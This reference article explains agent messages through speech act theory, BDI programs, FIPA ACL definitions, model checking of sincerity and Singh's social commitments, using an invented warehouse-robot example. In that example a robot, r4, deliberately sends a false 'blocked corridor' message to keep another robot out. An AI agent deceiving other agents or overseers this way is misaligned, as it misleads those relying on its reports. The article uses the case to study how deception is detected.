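# Explaining agents' messages by the beliefs and intentions behind them

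## Messages as actions by agents with beliefs and goals

A software agent is a program that pursues goals without a person directing each step. Agents that share a task or a space usually coordinate by sending messages. For example, a delivery robot might report a blocked corridor, or a scheduling program might ask another for a free hour. Anyone reading such a message, such as an engineer looking for a fault or another agent deciding how to respond, may want to know why the sender sent it. The answer could cite lines of code or, for a neural network, numerical weights, but people more often want the kind of explanation they give for each other's actions, which states what the sender believed and what it was trying to achieve.

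Explaining a message by the beliefs and intentions behind it draws on two bodies of philosophical work. In speech act theory, an utterance is an action by the speaker, and each kind of action is associated with a state of mind. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model began as an account of how people plan, and computer scientists later turned it into a design for programs.

### Speech acts

In *How to Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin drew attention to sentences that look like statements but are used to perform an act. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, if another person accepts it, rather than describing one. Austin coined the word "performative" for such an utterance and held that it is neither true nor false, though it can fail in other ways. In a misfire, the act does not take place, as when the purser rather than the captain conducts a wedding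 at sea. In an abuse, the act takes place but the speaker lacks the state of mind that should go with it, as when someone makes a promise he does not intend to keep.

Austin rejected the view that a promise is only the outward report of an inner act, because a cheat could then escape a promise by saying that the inner act never took place. His example is Hippolytus, in the Greek tragedy, who says that his tongue swore but his heart did not. Someone explaining a message can therefore use its words and circumstances to establish which act the sender performed, without knowing the sender's state of mind. But identifying the act does not prove that the sender had the state of mind that usually accompanies it.

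A speech act, or communicative act, is in present usage any utterance treated as an action, such as informing, requesting or promising. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, wrote the structure of such acts as F(p), where p is the content and F the force with which the speaker puts it forward. "The door is shut", "Shut the door!" and "Is the door shut?" share a content and differ in force, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out, and neither component determines the other. In ordinary language the hearer often has to work out the force. Many message formats for software agents spare the receiver this work by giving force a label of its own. In the message

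`tell blocked(c3)`

the content is that corridor c3 is blocked, and the label `tell` marks the message as an act of informing. Agent researchers borrowed Austin's word for this label, so that "performative" now means, in their field, the part of a message that says which speech act it is.

Searle counted at least twelve ways in which speech acts differ and built his classification mainly on three. One is the point of the act: a request is an attempt to get the hearer to do something. Another is what he named direction of fit, which shows most clearly when something goes wrong. If a `tell` does not match the world, the message is at fault, whereas a request that nobody has carried out calls for a change in the world. The remaining one matters most here. Each type of act expresses a type of mental state:

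| Act | State it expresses |
|---|---|
| stating, explaining, claiming | belief |
| requesting, ordering, pleading | want or desire |
| promising, vowing, threatening | intention |

Searle held that the speaker expresses the state "even if he is insincere". His evidence is that "I state that p but do not believe that p" sounds wrong, although it is not a contradiction, while "He stated that p but didn't really believe that p" sounds ordinary. An observer explaining somebody else's message speaks in the third person, so they can never rule out insincerity from the wording alone. Searle calls the expressed state the sincerity condition of the act. Treated as a requirement, the condition is that the sender actually has the state that the message expresses.

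Philosophers still disagree about what makes an utterance the act that it is. *Speech Acts*, by Harris, Fogal and Moss, sorts the theories into five families, based on convention, intention, function, expression and norms. These families direct an explainer to different mental states. On a simple expression theory, an utterance is an assertion because it expresses the speaker's belief. On a simple intention theory, it is an assertion because the speaker intends the hearer to form a belief and to recognise that intention. A warning about a corridor usually involves both a belief about the corridor and a purpose concerning the hearer, but only the belief appears in the content of the message.

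The intention theory also separates three outcomes that can succeed or fail independently. A speaker performs the act by uttering something with the right intention, communicates if the hearer recognises that intention, and gets the desired result if the hearer then responds as hoped. For example, if a robot understands a warning about a blocked corridor but drives into it anyway, the speaker has still warned it.

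### From a theory of intention to a program

One long-standing view in philosophy reduced intentions to beliefs and desires. On that view, intending to start the car is just having suitable wants and suitable beliefs about how to satisfy them. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that this leaves out planning. People decide in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive, and the plan then guides what they do later. Intentions must also meet a stricter standard than desires. Someone who knows there is time today to play basketball or finish a paper, but not both, can reasonably want to do both but would be irrational to intend both. Bratman (1987) developed these ideas into a full theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans.

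If he is right, an explanation that lists only an agent's beliefs and desires can be incomplete. When two options were equally attractive, those beliefs and desires fit the rejected option as well as the chosen one, so the explanation also needs to include the plan the agent settled on.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the theory to computing. They designed an architecture for agents that have limited time to reason, with "fairly direct representations" of beliefs, desires and intentions. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) traces working agent programs with this design back to the Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first, and its successor, dMARS. Anand Rao introduced the programming language AgentSpeak in 1996, and many researchers now write AgentSpeak programs for an interpreter named Jason.

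A BDI agent's program explicitly stores its beliefs, its desires or goals, and its intentions. The belief base lists what the agent currently takes to be true. In the early systems, according to Zuppiroli and colleagues, it held only plain facts about the present state of the world, with no "or" and no "if". It could contain `blocked(c3)`, but not "either c3 or c4 is blocked". *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes goals as desires that the agent is actively pursuing. A plan is a recipe that a programmer normally wrote beforehand. It names the goal it serves, lists steps (some of which may set further goals), and includes a context condition, which specifies the beliefs that must hold for the agent to select the plan. An intention is a plan that the agent has selected and is carrying out.

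Bratman noted that the word "plan" can mean either an abstract structure or the state of having adopted one. BDI programs separate the two by storing recipes in a library, whether or not the agent ever uses them, and counting as intentions only the recipes the agent is now carrying out. All of these terms are technical. Saying that a robot believes c3 is blocked means that its belief base contains a certain entry, and implies nothing about what believing is like.

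### The blocked corridor

A small example, invented for this reference and not taken from any published system, shows how the parts fit together. Robot r1 has to deliver parcel p7 through corridor c3. Robot r3 has told it that c3 is blocked. Robot r2 uses c3 as well, and the warning sign at the corridor is broken. In a notation close to AgentSpeak, r1's program looks like this:

```
// Beliefs
route(p7, c3).
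blocked(c3).          // r3 told r1 this
uses(r2, c3).
                      // no entry sign_works(c3): the sign is broken

// Goal
!deliver(p7).

// Delivery plan
+!deliver(P) : route(P, C) & blocked(C)
    <- !warn(C);
       !detour(P, C).

// Warning plan 1
+!warn(C) : blocked(C) & sign_works(C)
    <- light_sign(C).

// Warning plan 2
+!warn(C) : blocked(C) & uses(r2, C)
    <- write_log(C);
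       send(r2, tell, blocked(C)).
```

An exclamation mark introduces a goal, and capital letters are variables for parcels and corridors. Each plan has the goal that triggers it before the colon, a context condition between the colon and the arrow, and the steps after the arrow. The delivery plan means that to deliver a parcel whose route uses a blocked corridor, r1 first warns others about the corridor and then takes a detour. If two plans serve the same goal, r1 tries them in the order they appear.

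| Time step | What r1 does | Context condition it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | selects the delivery plan | p7's route uses c3, and c3 is blocked |
| 2 | selects warning plan 2 | c3 is blocked, and r2 uses c3 |
| 3 | writes the log entry | none |
| 4 | sends r2 `tell blocked(c3)` | none |

At step 2 the agent skips warning plan 1 because its belief base does not contain the belief that the sign works. The detour comes after step 4.

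The empty cells also matter, because this program checks a context condition only when it selects a plan. If r3 reported between steps 2 and 4 that c3 was clear again, r1 would still send the warning. As a safeguard, designers can add a separate module to the BDI architecture that decides when to undo an earlier commitment, as Cariani describes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. In a program without such a module, the belief that explains a message may be one that the agent held when it chose the plan but had lost by the time it sent the message.

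### What "why did it send that?" can ask

The question can be a request for several different pieces of information. Someone might be asking about the message's content, and want to know why r1 reported a blocked corridor instead of advising r2 to take another route. Or they might be asking about the receiver, and want to know why r1 told only r2.

The timing of a message can also be puzzling. r1 learned of the blockage from r3 before step 1 and sent nothing then, so the belief that c3 is blocked cannot by itself explain a message at step 4. Zuppiroli and colleagues listed eighteen questions that a formal description of an agent's mental states should answer, and several concern this kind of history: what triggered a mental process, when a state arose, and which states held at a particular time.

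Someone might also ask why r1 sent a message at all. Austin observed that people can often perform an act of exactly the same kind without words, for instance by placing a bet with a coin in a machine. r1 can warn others without words by using the sign, and the programmer put that option first, so an explanation of why r1 sent a message has to mention what ruled the sign out. r1 never had the option of taking the detour silently, because every plan in the program for a blocked route includes a warning. The explanation for why it did not stay silent therefore lies with the person who wrote the delivery plan.

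### Expressed, producing and inferred states

The phrase "the belief behind the message" can refer to three things. The expressed state is the belief or intention that a message conveys by its type and content, whether or not the sender has it. The producing state is the set of beliefs, goals and plans that caused the sender to send the message. The inferred state is what an observer attributes to the sender from the available evidence.

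r1's warning expresses the belief that c3 is blocked, and r1 has that belief, so the warning is sincere. The producing state is nevertheless much larger than the expressed one. It takes in the delivery goal, the belief that r2 uses the corridor and the selection of the second warning plan, and r2 can read none of this in the message.

All three can also differ from one another. Suppose that another robot, r4, sends r2 the message `tell blocked(c5)` even though it believes that c5 is clear, because it wants the corridor to itself. A human supervisor sees on the cameras that c5 is empty while crates fill the neighbouring corridor c6, and concludes that r4 has mixed up the labels.

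| State | In r4's case |
|---|---|
| Expressed | the belief that c5 is blocked |
| Producing | the belief that c5 is clear, and the goal of keeping r2 out of it |
| Inferred | the belief that c6 is blocked, and the goal of warning r2 |

The supervisor's inference is reasonable, because everything on the screen is consistent with an honest mix-up. Harris and colleagues describe one account on which expressing a thought means giving strong but defeasible evidence of having it. In r4's message, that evidence is misleading.

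People make inferences like the supervisor's all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that hearers can work out a speaker's unstated purpose by looking for the best explanation of the utterance. If a stranger on the subway remarks that you are standing on his foot, he most likely wants you to move. The method fails when two explanations are equally good. Someone who asks whether you intend to quit smoking may be suggesting that you quit, or may merely hope that you will. Even a plainly deliberate act does not always reveal the agent's intention. Bratman imagines a skilled player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. He hits one, and surely hits it intentionally. But if he intended to hit that target, by symmetry he also intended to hit the other,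 and it would be irrational to intend both when he knew he could not hit both. Trying for each was still sensible, so Bratman concludes that the player hit the target intentionally without specifically intending to hit it.

How much an explainer must infer about the state that produced a message depends on how the sender works. A BDI program can keep a log of its past beliefs, goals and actions, and Sado and colleagues describe systems that select their explanations from such a log. With r4's log, the supervisor could find the entry showing that r4 believed c5 was clear. Agents built on large language models (neural networks that generate text) have no equivalent log in the model itself. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast the explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans of older agents with knowledge that is implicit in billions of numerical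 weights. If a user writes in a prompt that Google has a new chief executive, the model will use the claim for the rest of the session, but its weights will not change. Developers often attach a memory that people can inspect, which shows what text was available to the model but not which parts of it, if any, led the model to write its message.

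## Defining a message by the belief or intention it expresses

From the late 1970s onwards, computer scientists tried to make messages more informative by specifying the beliefs and intentions a sender must have to use each type of message. A definition of this kind, called a mentalistic semantics, gives the meaning of a type such as `tell` or `request` in terms of what the sender and receiver believe and intend. If every sender keeps to the definitions, a receiver, or an observer who cannot read the sender's log, can infer part of the sender's state of mind from the message's type and content alone.

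### Informing and requesting as steps in a plan

Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, treated informing and requesting as actions that a planning program can choose, like moving from one place to another. Such a program stores each action with its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which hold afterwards. To move, an agent must be at the first place, and afterwards it is at the second. For speech acts, the preconditions and effects are mostly about beliefs and wants. To inform a hearer of something, the speaker must believe it and want to perform the act. Afterwards, the hearer believes that the speaker believes it.

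The hearer may still disagree, so Cohen and Perrault put persuasion into a separate step, CONVINCE, in which the hearer goes from "the speaker believes this" to "this is true". They kept this step very simple, so hearers accept whatever they think the speaker believes. They admit in a footnote that a speaker could then tell a lie, see the hearer accept it, and come to believe it because the hearer does.

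The program plans backwards from a goal. If robot r1 wants r2 to believe that corridor c3 is blocked, the plan looks like this:

```
Goal:      r2 believes that c3 is blocked

CONVINCE   achieves the goal
           needs: r2 believes that r1 believes c3 is blocked

INFORM     achieves what CONVINCE needs
           needs: r1 believes that c3 is blocked   (already true)
```

Each step is in the plan because the step above it requires it, so the plan also explains the message. The chain can start from a physical goal too. In one of Cohen and Perrault's examples, the program's goal is for John to be outside the room. John will leave only if he wants to, so the program plans a request.

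These plans show that Searle's sincerity condition (the want behind a request, the belief behind a statement) covers two different things. In the plan for John, wanting him to leave is the reason for the request. In the corridor plan, believing that c3 is blocked only makes r1 able to inform r2. r1 informs r2 because it wants r2 to believe that c3 is blocked. Explaining r1's message by saying "because it believed c3 was blocked" therefore gives a condition for the act but leaves out its purpose.

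Searle also held that a request is pointless if the hearer is obviously going to do the thing anyway. Cohen and Perrault saw no need to include this condition in the definition of a request, because their planner never adds an action whose effect it believes will hold anyway. The same rule keeps it from planning redundant messages and from planning to open a door it believes is already open.

Messages sent through a third party caused more trouble. Suppose a planner wants a child to tell a visitor that the key is in the closet. Under the first definition of informing, the planner had to believe beforehand that the child already believed this, which is unreasonable. Cohen and Perrault changed the precondition from "the speaker believes the proposition" to the proposition itself, as judged by the planner. This fixes the planning problem, but the definition now requires the planner, who may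 not be the sender, to believe the proposition. They noted that hearers will still assume that speakers believe what they say, and that an intermediary who passes on a message without believing it can be accused of insincerity.

### Deriving requests from rational action

In *Speech Acts and Rationality*, Cohen and Levesque questioned whether a hearer needs to recognise a request as a request. The systems they criticised had to classify each utterance before responding to it, although the beliefs and goals involved were already enough to determine the response. They restated the result in *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication* (1988), which appeared as a chapter in the 1990 collection *Intentions in communication* by Cohen, Morgan and Pollack.

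Cohen and Levesque's logic has four basic operators, covering belief, mutual belief, goals and what is true after an action. They assume that uttering an imperative sentence makes a certain goal of the speaker's known, and then derive what follows from general principles. One of the steps is called shared recognition. If the hearer takes it to be mutually believed with the speaker that the speaker has goal p, and that the speaker believes p can never hold without q, then the hearer also takes it to be mutually believed that the speaker has goal q. By chaining such steps, Cohen and Levesque show how knowledge of a speaker's goals can lead a hearer to act. They call one such chain a "request", and the conditions that license it include the ones Searle had listed.

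The theory also needed an account of commitment. Cohen and Levesque define a persistent goal as one that an agent keeps until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. In a companion paper, *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), they used this kind of commitment to analyse the three roles Bratman had given intentions.

An explainer should use the word "goal" carefully here, because the logic describes everything implicit in an agent's choices. An agent's goals include whatever it believes to be inevitable, on the grounds that it accepts what it cannot change. If r1 believes that c3 will stay narrower than c4 whatever anyone does, then c3's being narrower is one of r1's goals, but that is not a reason for r1 to send a warning. Belief is also broad in this logic, since agents believe all the consequences of what they believe. But r1's actual belief base has only a few entries,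 and an explanation of its message should cite entries that made a difference to the message.

### KQML and FIPA ACL

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), an early and widely used message language for agents, came out of American research in the early 1990s on sharing knowledge between programs. Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin later defined its performatives by preconditions, postconditions and completion conditions, written in terms of belief, knowledge, wanting and intention. Under their definition of `tell`, the sender must believe the content and must know that the receiver wants to know about it. The act is complete when the receiver knows that the sender believes the content. r1's warning would not meet the requirement about the receiver, because r2 never asked about c3.

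The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, set out to write a common standard. One submission, *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, offered a message language named ARCOL and described speech act theory as the traditional basis for defining messages. FIPA (2002) later published a library of 22 communicative acts as part of its agent communication language, FIPA ACL. FIPA describes the logic behind the library as similar in many respects to Cohen and Levesque's. Developers can leave out nearly all of the acts, but an agent that uses one has to follow its definition.

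Each definition has two parts. The feasibility preconditions (FP) must hold for an agent to plan the act. The rational effect (RE) is the result for which an agent selects the act, although sending the message does not guarantee it. For an agent i that informs an agent j of a proposition φ, FIPA gives:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
    FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
    RE:  B_j φ
```

`B_i φ` means that i believes φ. `Bif_j φ` means that j believes either φ or its opposite. `Uif_j φ` means that j is uncertain but leans one way, thinking either φ or its opposite more likely. The definition then comes apart as follows:

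| Part | In words | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `B_i φ` | i believes φ | sincerity condition |
| `¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)` | i does not believe that j already has a view on φ, firm or tentative | rules out redundant messages |
| `B_j φ` | j believes φ | rational effect |

The negation sign in the middle row applies to the sender's belief, so the sender only has to lack a belief about the receiver's views. A sender that knows nothing about the receiver therefore meets the condition. FIPA says explicitly that the sender need not find out what the receiver knows.

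This middle condition also separates `inform` from two similar acts. If r1 believed that r2 already suspected a blockage, it should use `confirm`. If r1 believed that r2 thought c3 was clear, it should use `disconfirm` on the proposition that c3 is clear. FIPA designed the preconditions to make these acts mutually exclusive, so the choice of act gives some information about what the sender believes about the receiver, as well as about the corridor.

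For a request that j perform an action a, the definition is:

```
<i, request(j, a)>
    FP:  FP(a)[i\j]  ∧  B_i Agent(j, a)  ∧  ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
    RE:  Done(a)
```

The first term covers the preconditions of a that concern i's own state of mind. For instance, when i asks j whether φ is true, in FIPA this term becomes the condition that i has no view on φ. The second term means that i believes j is the agent who would perform a. The last precondition is that i does not believe j already intends to get a done. The rational effect is that a has been done.

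The formal annex of FIPA's specification gives a different version of this definition. It replaces the last precondition with `B_i ¬PG_j Done(a)`, which means that i believes the completion of a is not one of j's persistent goals. A sender that knows nothing about j's plans satisfies the first version but not the second. Someone who explains a request from its preconditions would therefore attribute this extra belief to the sender only under the annex's version.

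Neither version includes a precondition that i wants a done, although a request expresses that want. FIPA supplies it through a general rule that an agent that intends to perform a communicative act also intends its rational effect. A receiver that observes the act should believe that the sender intends this effect. It is also entitled to believe that the sender's preconditions held, except any that refer to time.

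### What the type of r1's message explains

With the corridor message filled in, and FIPA's label in place of `tell`, the definition becomes:

```
<r1, inform(r2, blocked(c3))>
    FP:  B_r1 blocked(c3)
         ∧ ¬B_r1(Bif_r2 blocked(c3) ∨ Uif_r2 blocked(c3))
    RE:  B_r2 blocked(c3)
```

Anyone with a copy of the standard can turn this into an explanation without access to r1's program: r1 believed that c3 was blocked, intended r2 to believe it too, and did not think that r2 had a view on this.

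The explanation is correct for r1, though the part about intention takes some interpretation. r1's belief base records the blockage but has no entry about r2's views. Its program has a goal of warning others about the corridor, but no line specifies what r2 should come to believe. FIPA allows for this because it does not prescribe how to build an agent. An intention can be stored in an explicit data structure, as in a BDI agent, or be implicit in "the call stack and programming assumptions" of a simple Java program. In the second case, the intention is part of how the designer understands the code, and an observer might not find it in the running program.

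The explanation would be exactly the same for very different senders. Imagine one robot that reports every blockage to every other robot, and another that is answering a question from r2. Both could send r2 this message while meeting all the conditions. FIPA's commentary on `inform` remarks that the sender has "(somehow) generated the intention" that the receiver should know, perhaps because somebody asked. Most of what an engineer would want to know about r1 falls under that "somehow":

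| Question about the message | What the `inform` definition gives | What r1's program gives |
|---|---|---|
| What was it for? | r2 should believe that c3 is blocked | r1 was delivering p7, and its delivery plan includes a warning |
| Why r2? | r1 did not believe that r2 had a view, which may be true of every other robot too | r1 believed that r2 uses c3 |
| Why then? | the conditions held from the moment r1 accepted r3's report | r1 had started the delivery plan and written the log entry |
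| Why a message and not the sign? | nothing | r1 had no belief that the sign worked |

Cohen and Perrault's plans could fill some of these gaps, since a plan can connect a message to the physical goal it serves. The FIPA definition includes only the last link of such a plan, and the rest is known only to the sender. A receiver may try to reconstruct the missing links, but Cohen and Perrault point out that the result depends on which plan the receiver infers, so no definition can specify it in advance.

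Some FIPA acts carry a reason in their content. If r2 offered to clear the crates out of c3, r1 could send `reject-proposal` and add that the job would take too long. FIPA asks readers to treat such a reason as the cause of the rejection. But because "it is in general hard to relate cause to effect", its formal definition requires only that the sender believed the reason to be true at the time. r1 could comply with the definition by giving a statement it believed but that played no part in its decision.

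### Senders that do not obey the definition

An observer can rely on what a message type implies about the sender only if the sender follows the standard. In the case of r4's lie about c5, the definition of `inform` implies that r4 believed c5 was blocked and wanted r2 to know. The message expresses that belief and intention, but they only partly explain why r4 sent it. r4 did not believe c5 was blocked, though it did want r2 to believe so, as an honest sender would.

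FIPA's logic does not allow for r4 because it assumes that preconditions hold whenever an act takes place. A footnote places agents that might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, beyond the scope of the specification. In practice, a developer can label a message `inform` without giving the agent any beliefs. JADE, a widely used Java platform for building FIPA agents, did not enforce the definitions. According to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*, the add-on was written because the platform did not explicitly take the meaning of FIPA messages into account. At its basic level, the add-on rejects messages whose content is of the wrong kind, such as an `inform` that contains an action instead of a proposition.

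An honest sender can also relay a message without believing it. FIPA distinguishes strong proxying, in which the intermediary must itself believe what it passes on, from weak proxying, in which it says only that the original sender intends to inform the receiver. If r1 had doubted r3's report, it could sincerely have told r2 that r3 wanted to report a blockage in c3, whether or not the corridor was clear.

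FIPA acknowledged that it had no way to show that a given agent conforms to the definitions. Munindar Singh's main objection to defining messages by mental states was that no one can check from the outside whether an agent conforms.

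## Checking from outside whether a sender meant what it said

Suppose the company that built r1 claims that r1 follows FIPA's definition of `inform`. A customer who has r1's program and the definition might want to check this claim independently. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, calls this conformance testing. He had argued the year before that it is a problem of program verification, which means proving that a program always meets a stated requirement.

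### Sincerity as a requirement on a program

The check has three steps:

1. Take from the definition the condition that a sender must satisfy. For `inform`, this could be that the sender believes the content.
2. Write a logical description of everything the program can do, which computer scientists call its theory.
3. Prove from the theory that the condition holds whenever the program sends the message.

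Theoretical computer science already had methods for the last two steps. According to Wooldridge, the first step is difficult for FIPA's language because its conditions refer to beliefs and intentions, and nobody knew how to attribute these to programs in general. A Java program might have a variable named `blocked`, but no general rule determines whether a robot running it believes that c3 is blocked when the variable is true. Without such a rule, an observer cannot prove or refute the company's claim.

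Even with a rule, the proof can be hard to find. If both the theory and the condition can be written in propositional logic (plain statements joined by "and", "or" and "not"), the problem is co-NP-complete, and the time every known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the formulas. Adding operators such as "always" and "eventually" makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. If the logic can also make general statements about all objects, as Wooldridge's can, no algorithm can decide every case.

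Wooldridge solved the problem of attribution by replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that he calls grounded, meaning that it has a definite interpretation in the states of a program. An agent's local state consists of its current position in its program and the values of its variables. The agent knows φ if φ is true at every moment of a run at which it is in the same local state as now. His rule for `inform` is then:

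```
do_i(inform_ij(φ))  ⇒  K_i φ
```

In words, whenever agent i informs agent j of φ, i knows φ. The agent does not have to store φ anywhere, as long as it is never in this local state when φ is false. Wooldridge illustrates the rule with a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
x := 5
if x = 5, skip the next line
inform(x ≠ 5)
while x ≤ 6:  x := x + 1
inform(x > 6)
```

The program never reaches the false message. It sends the other one when x is 7. An agent always knows the values of its own variables, so the program knows that x is greater than 6. It therefore passes the test. But the program has no goals or plans, so passing doesn't show why it tells anyone the value of x.

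Grounded knowledge also changes what the rule requires. An agent can only know what is true, because the present moment is one of the moments that count. If r3 was mistaken and c3 is clear, r1 does not know that c3 is blocked, so its honest warning breaks the rule just as r4's lie about c5 does. To tell a lie from a mistake, an observer needs a notion of belief that allows false beliefs.

### Model checking agents that store their beliefs

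One way to get such a notion is to build it into the programming language. Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, created a language named MABLE that resembles C but gives each agent data structures for beliefs, desires and intentions. A MABLE agent believes whatever is in its belief set, true or not. The compiler passes the program to a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a system in search of one that violates a stated property. For r1's warning, the property would look roughly like this:

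```
claim [] (
    (happens r1 send(inform r2 of (c3_blocked == 1));)
    -> (believe r1 (c3_blocked == 1))
);
```

The brackets `[]` mean "always", so the property is that whenever r1 is about to send the warning, it believes the content.

Wooldridge and colleagues checked a property of this form on two agents that inform each other about the values of variables. Their program put the belief that a is 10 into the first agent's belief set, and the model checker confirmed that the agent held this belief whenever it sent the message. They then deleted the line that inserted the belief and let the agent send messages unconditionally, and the check failed. A developer can also prevent insincere messages instead of looking for them, by making belief a precondition in the file that defines `inform`. The agent then waits to send a message until it believes the content, and waits forever if it never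 does.

The property covers only part of FIPA's definition, since it leaves out what the sender thinks about the receiver's views. The method also works only for closed systems with a finite number of states. A MABLE program cannot take input from outside while it runs, so a developer has to write the environment as another agent. Checking each of two properties of a task-allocation program with three agents and about 250 lines of code took about six minutes on a 500 MHz PC.

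Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, built a verifier for programs in existing BDI languages, so developers do not have to rewrite their agents in a special one. To find out whether an agent believes something, the verifier by default uses the same procedure that the agent uses to test the context conditions of its plans. Belief in this sense is therefore closely tied to what the agent does. The verifier can also check goals, intentions, actions and facts about the environment. With B for belief and A for the agent's latest action, the sincerity of r1's warning becomes:

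```
always ( A(r1, send(r2, tell, blocked(c3)))  →  B(r1, blocked(c3)) )
```

r1's program fails this check if r3 can withdraw its report between steps 2 and 4, because r1 does not test its belief again before sending the warning. A model checker that covers r3's behaviour would find such a run even if it had never happened in the warehouse. So a sender can violate the sincerity condition because of the way its program times its checks, without any goal of deceiving anyone.

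An observer can separate lies from mistakes by comparing a message's content with both the agent's beliefs and the facts of the environment. Dennis and colleagues want to go further and verify why an agent chose a course of action, including what it believed and intended. For example, an engineer could check that r1 always has the goal of delivering a parcel when it sends a warning. This kind of check shows which beliefs and goals accompany the message, but not whether they produced it. If r1's belief base always contained the belief that c4 is wider than c3, the verifier would confirm that r1 has this belief whenever it warns r2, even though no plan in the program uses it.

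The verifier does not handle beliefs about other agents' beliefs, so it cannot check FIPA's condition about r2's views. It was also slow. In a test with two simulated robots collecting rubbish on a five-by-five grid, checking one property took nine hours and 23,655 states. An earlier system, written for a single agent language and using a faster model checker, checked the same property in 65 seconds. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. For robots in a real warehouse, the developer has to use a simplified model of the building, so a proof that r1 is sincere holds only as far as the model resembles the warehouse.

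### Singh's objection and his alternative

All of these checks require the sender's program. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh considered open systems such as online markets, where different companies supply agents that serve different interests. He argues that the beliefs and intentions of such agents "cannot be uniformly determined". He adds that access to the code would not be enough, because current theories do not yield a unique set of beliefs even for someone who knows exactly how the agent works. Most programs have no data structure labelled "beliefs". Even if two programs have one with identical entries, they can behave differently because the rest of their code differs.

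The design of Dennis and colleagues' verifier partly supports him. Whoever adds a new agent language can supply a different procedure for deciding what an agent believes, and whether an agent is judged sincere depends on that procedure. But Dennis and colleagues verified a system whose agents were written in three different languages, so the lack of a uniform notion of belief is manageable if one team has all the programs and settles the procedures beforehand.

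Singh also objects on philosophical grounds that communication is public while mental states are private. Raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whether or not the bidder meant to make one, and pressing "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge whatever the customer was thinking. Austin had similarly held that a cheat can't escape a promise by saying he never inwardly meant it.

In place of mental states, Singh defines messages by social commitments. A social commitment is a publicly recorded obligation of one agent to another, created by a message. He takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that anyone who communicates makes three claims: that the message is true, that it is sincere and that the speaker is justified in sending it. Each claim becomes a commitment. For r1's warning, with G as the group within which the robots communicate, they are:

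| Claim | Commitment | In words |
|---|---|---|
| truth | `C(r1, r2, blocked(c3))` | r1 answers to r2 for c3 being blocked |
| sincerity | `C(r1, r2, r1 B blocked(c3))` | r1 answers to r2 for believing that c3 is blocked |
| justification | `C(r1, G, inform(r1, r2, blocked(c3)) ⇝ blocked(c3))` | r1 answers to the group for having reason to know what it reports |

An observer can list these commitments by reading the messages, but checking whether r1 has kept them is harder. r2 can test the claim to truth by looking at the corridor, and an authority within the group can rule on the claim to justification. To check sincerity, r2 would have to infer r1's beliefs from its other messages and actions, and Singh accepts that nobody can do this reliably in an open system. Belief is therefore still part of his definition of `inform`, but agents can use the rest of the definition without establishing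 what the sender believed.

Singh's treatment of requests departs further from Searle's, in which a request expresses a want. For Singh, a request commits the sender to the claim that the receiver has agreed to accept such requests. It does not commit the sender to wanting the result, so a robot that asks for help it does not want does not break a commitment by asking.

### What a public record shows about the warning

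Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, describe a recent set of tools in this tradition. They still reject definitions based on beliefs and intentions, on the grounds that the internal representations of independently built agents are hidden. Their tools work with information protocols, in which a designer specifies the information that each message requires and the information it creates. In their notation, r3's report and r1's warning could look like this:

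```
r3 -> r1: Report[out ID key, out corridor, out status]
r1 -> r2: Warning[in ID key, in corridor, in status]
```

An item marked `out` gets its value when the agent sends the message. An item marked `in` must already have a value in the sender's local state. "Local state" has a narrower meaning here than it does for Wooldridge, because it contains only the messages that the agent has sent and received. After step 4, r1's local state would be:

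```
Report(1, c3, blocked)      // received from r3
Warning(1, c3, blocked)     // sent to r2
```

This partly explains why r1 sent the warning, because it shows that r1 got the information from r3. Neither FIPA's definition nor Singh's list of commitments would show that. But r1 could have sent the warning at any time after the report, or not at all, and the record does not mention the parcel or the broken sign.

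Chopra and colleagues deliberately leave such decisions out of the protocol, so that each agent's owner can follow a private policy. In Kiko, one of their programming tools, a component called an adapter lists the messages an agent may currently send, and the developer writes separate code that chooses among them. In one example, the protocol lets a buyer pay at any time after ordering, but the buyer's code pays at 17:00 every day and only for goods already shipped. Someone watching the messages for a few weeks might guess this policy, but the protocol would equally allow a buyer that pays at random.

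Their verifier, Tango, checks whether a protocol can always run to completion and whether two messages could give conflicting values to the same item. This took about a millisecond for a small purchase protocol, compared with nine hours in Dennis and colleagues' test. But the two tools check different properties, and Tango's result would be the same if every participant were lying.

Commitments add a record of what each sender answers for. How much this reveals about sincerity becomes clearer when the content of a message and the sender's belief vary independently:

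| Case | Commitment to truth | Sender's belief |
|---|---|---|
| r1 warns about c3, which is blocked | kept | matches the message |
| r1 warns about c3, but r3's report was wrong | broken | matches the message |
| r4 warns about c5, which it knows is clear | broken | contradicts the message |
| r4 warns about c5, thinking it clear, but crates have just fallen there | kept | contradicts the message |

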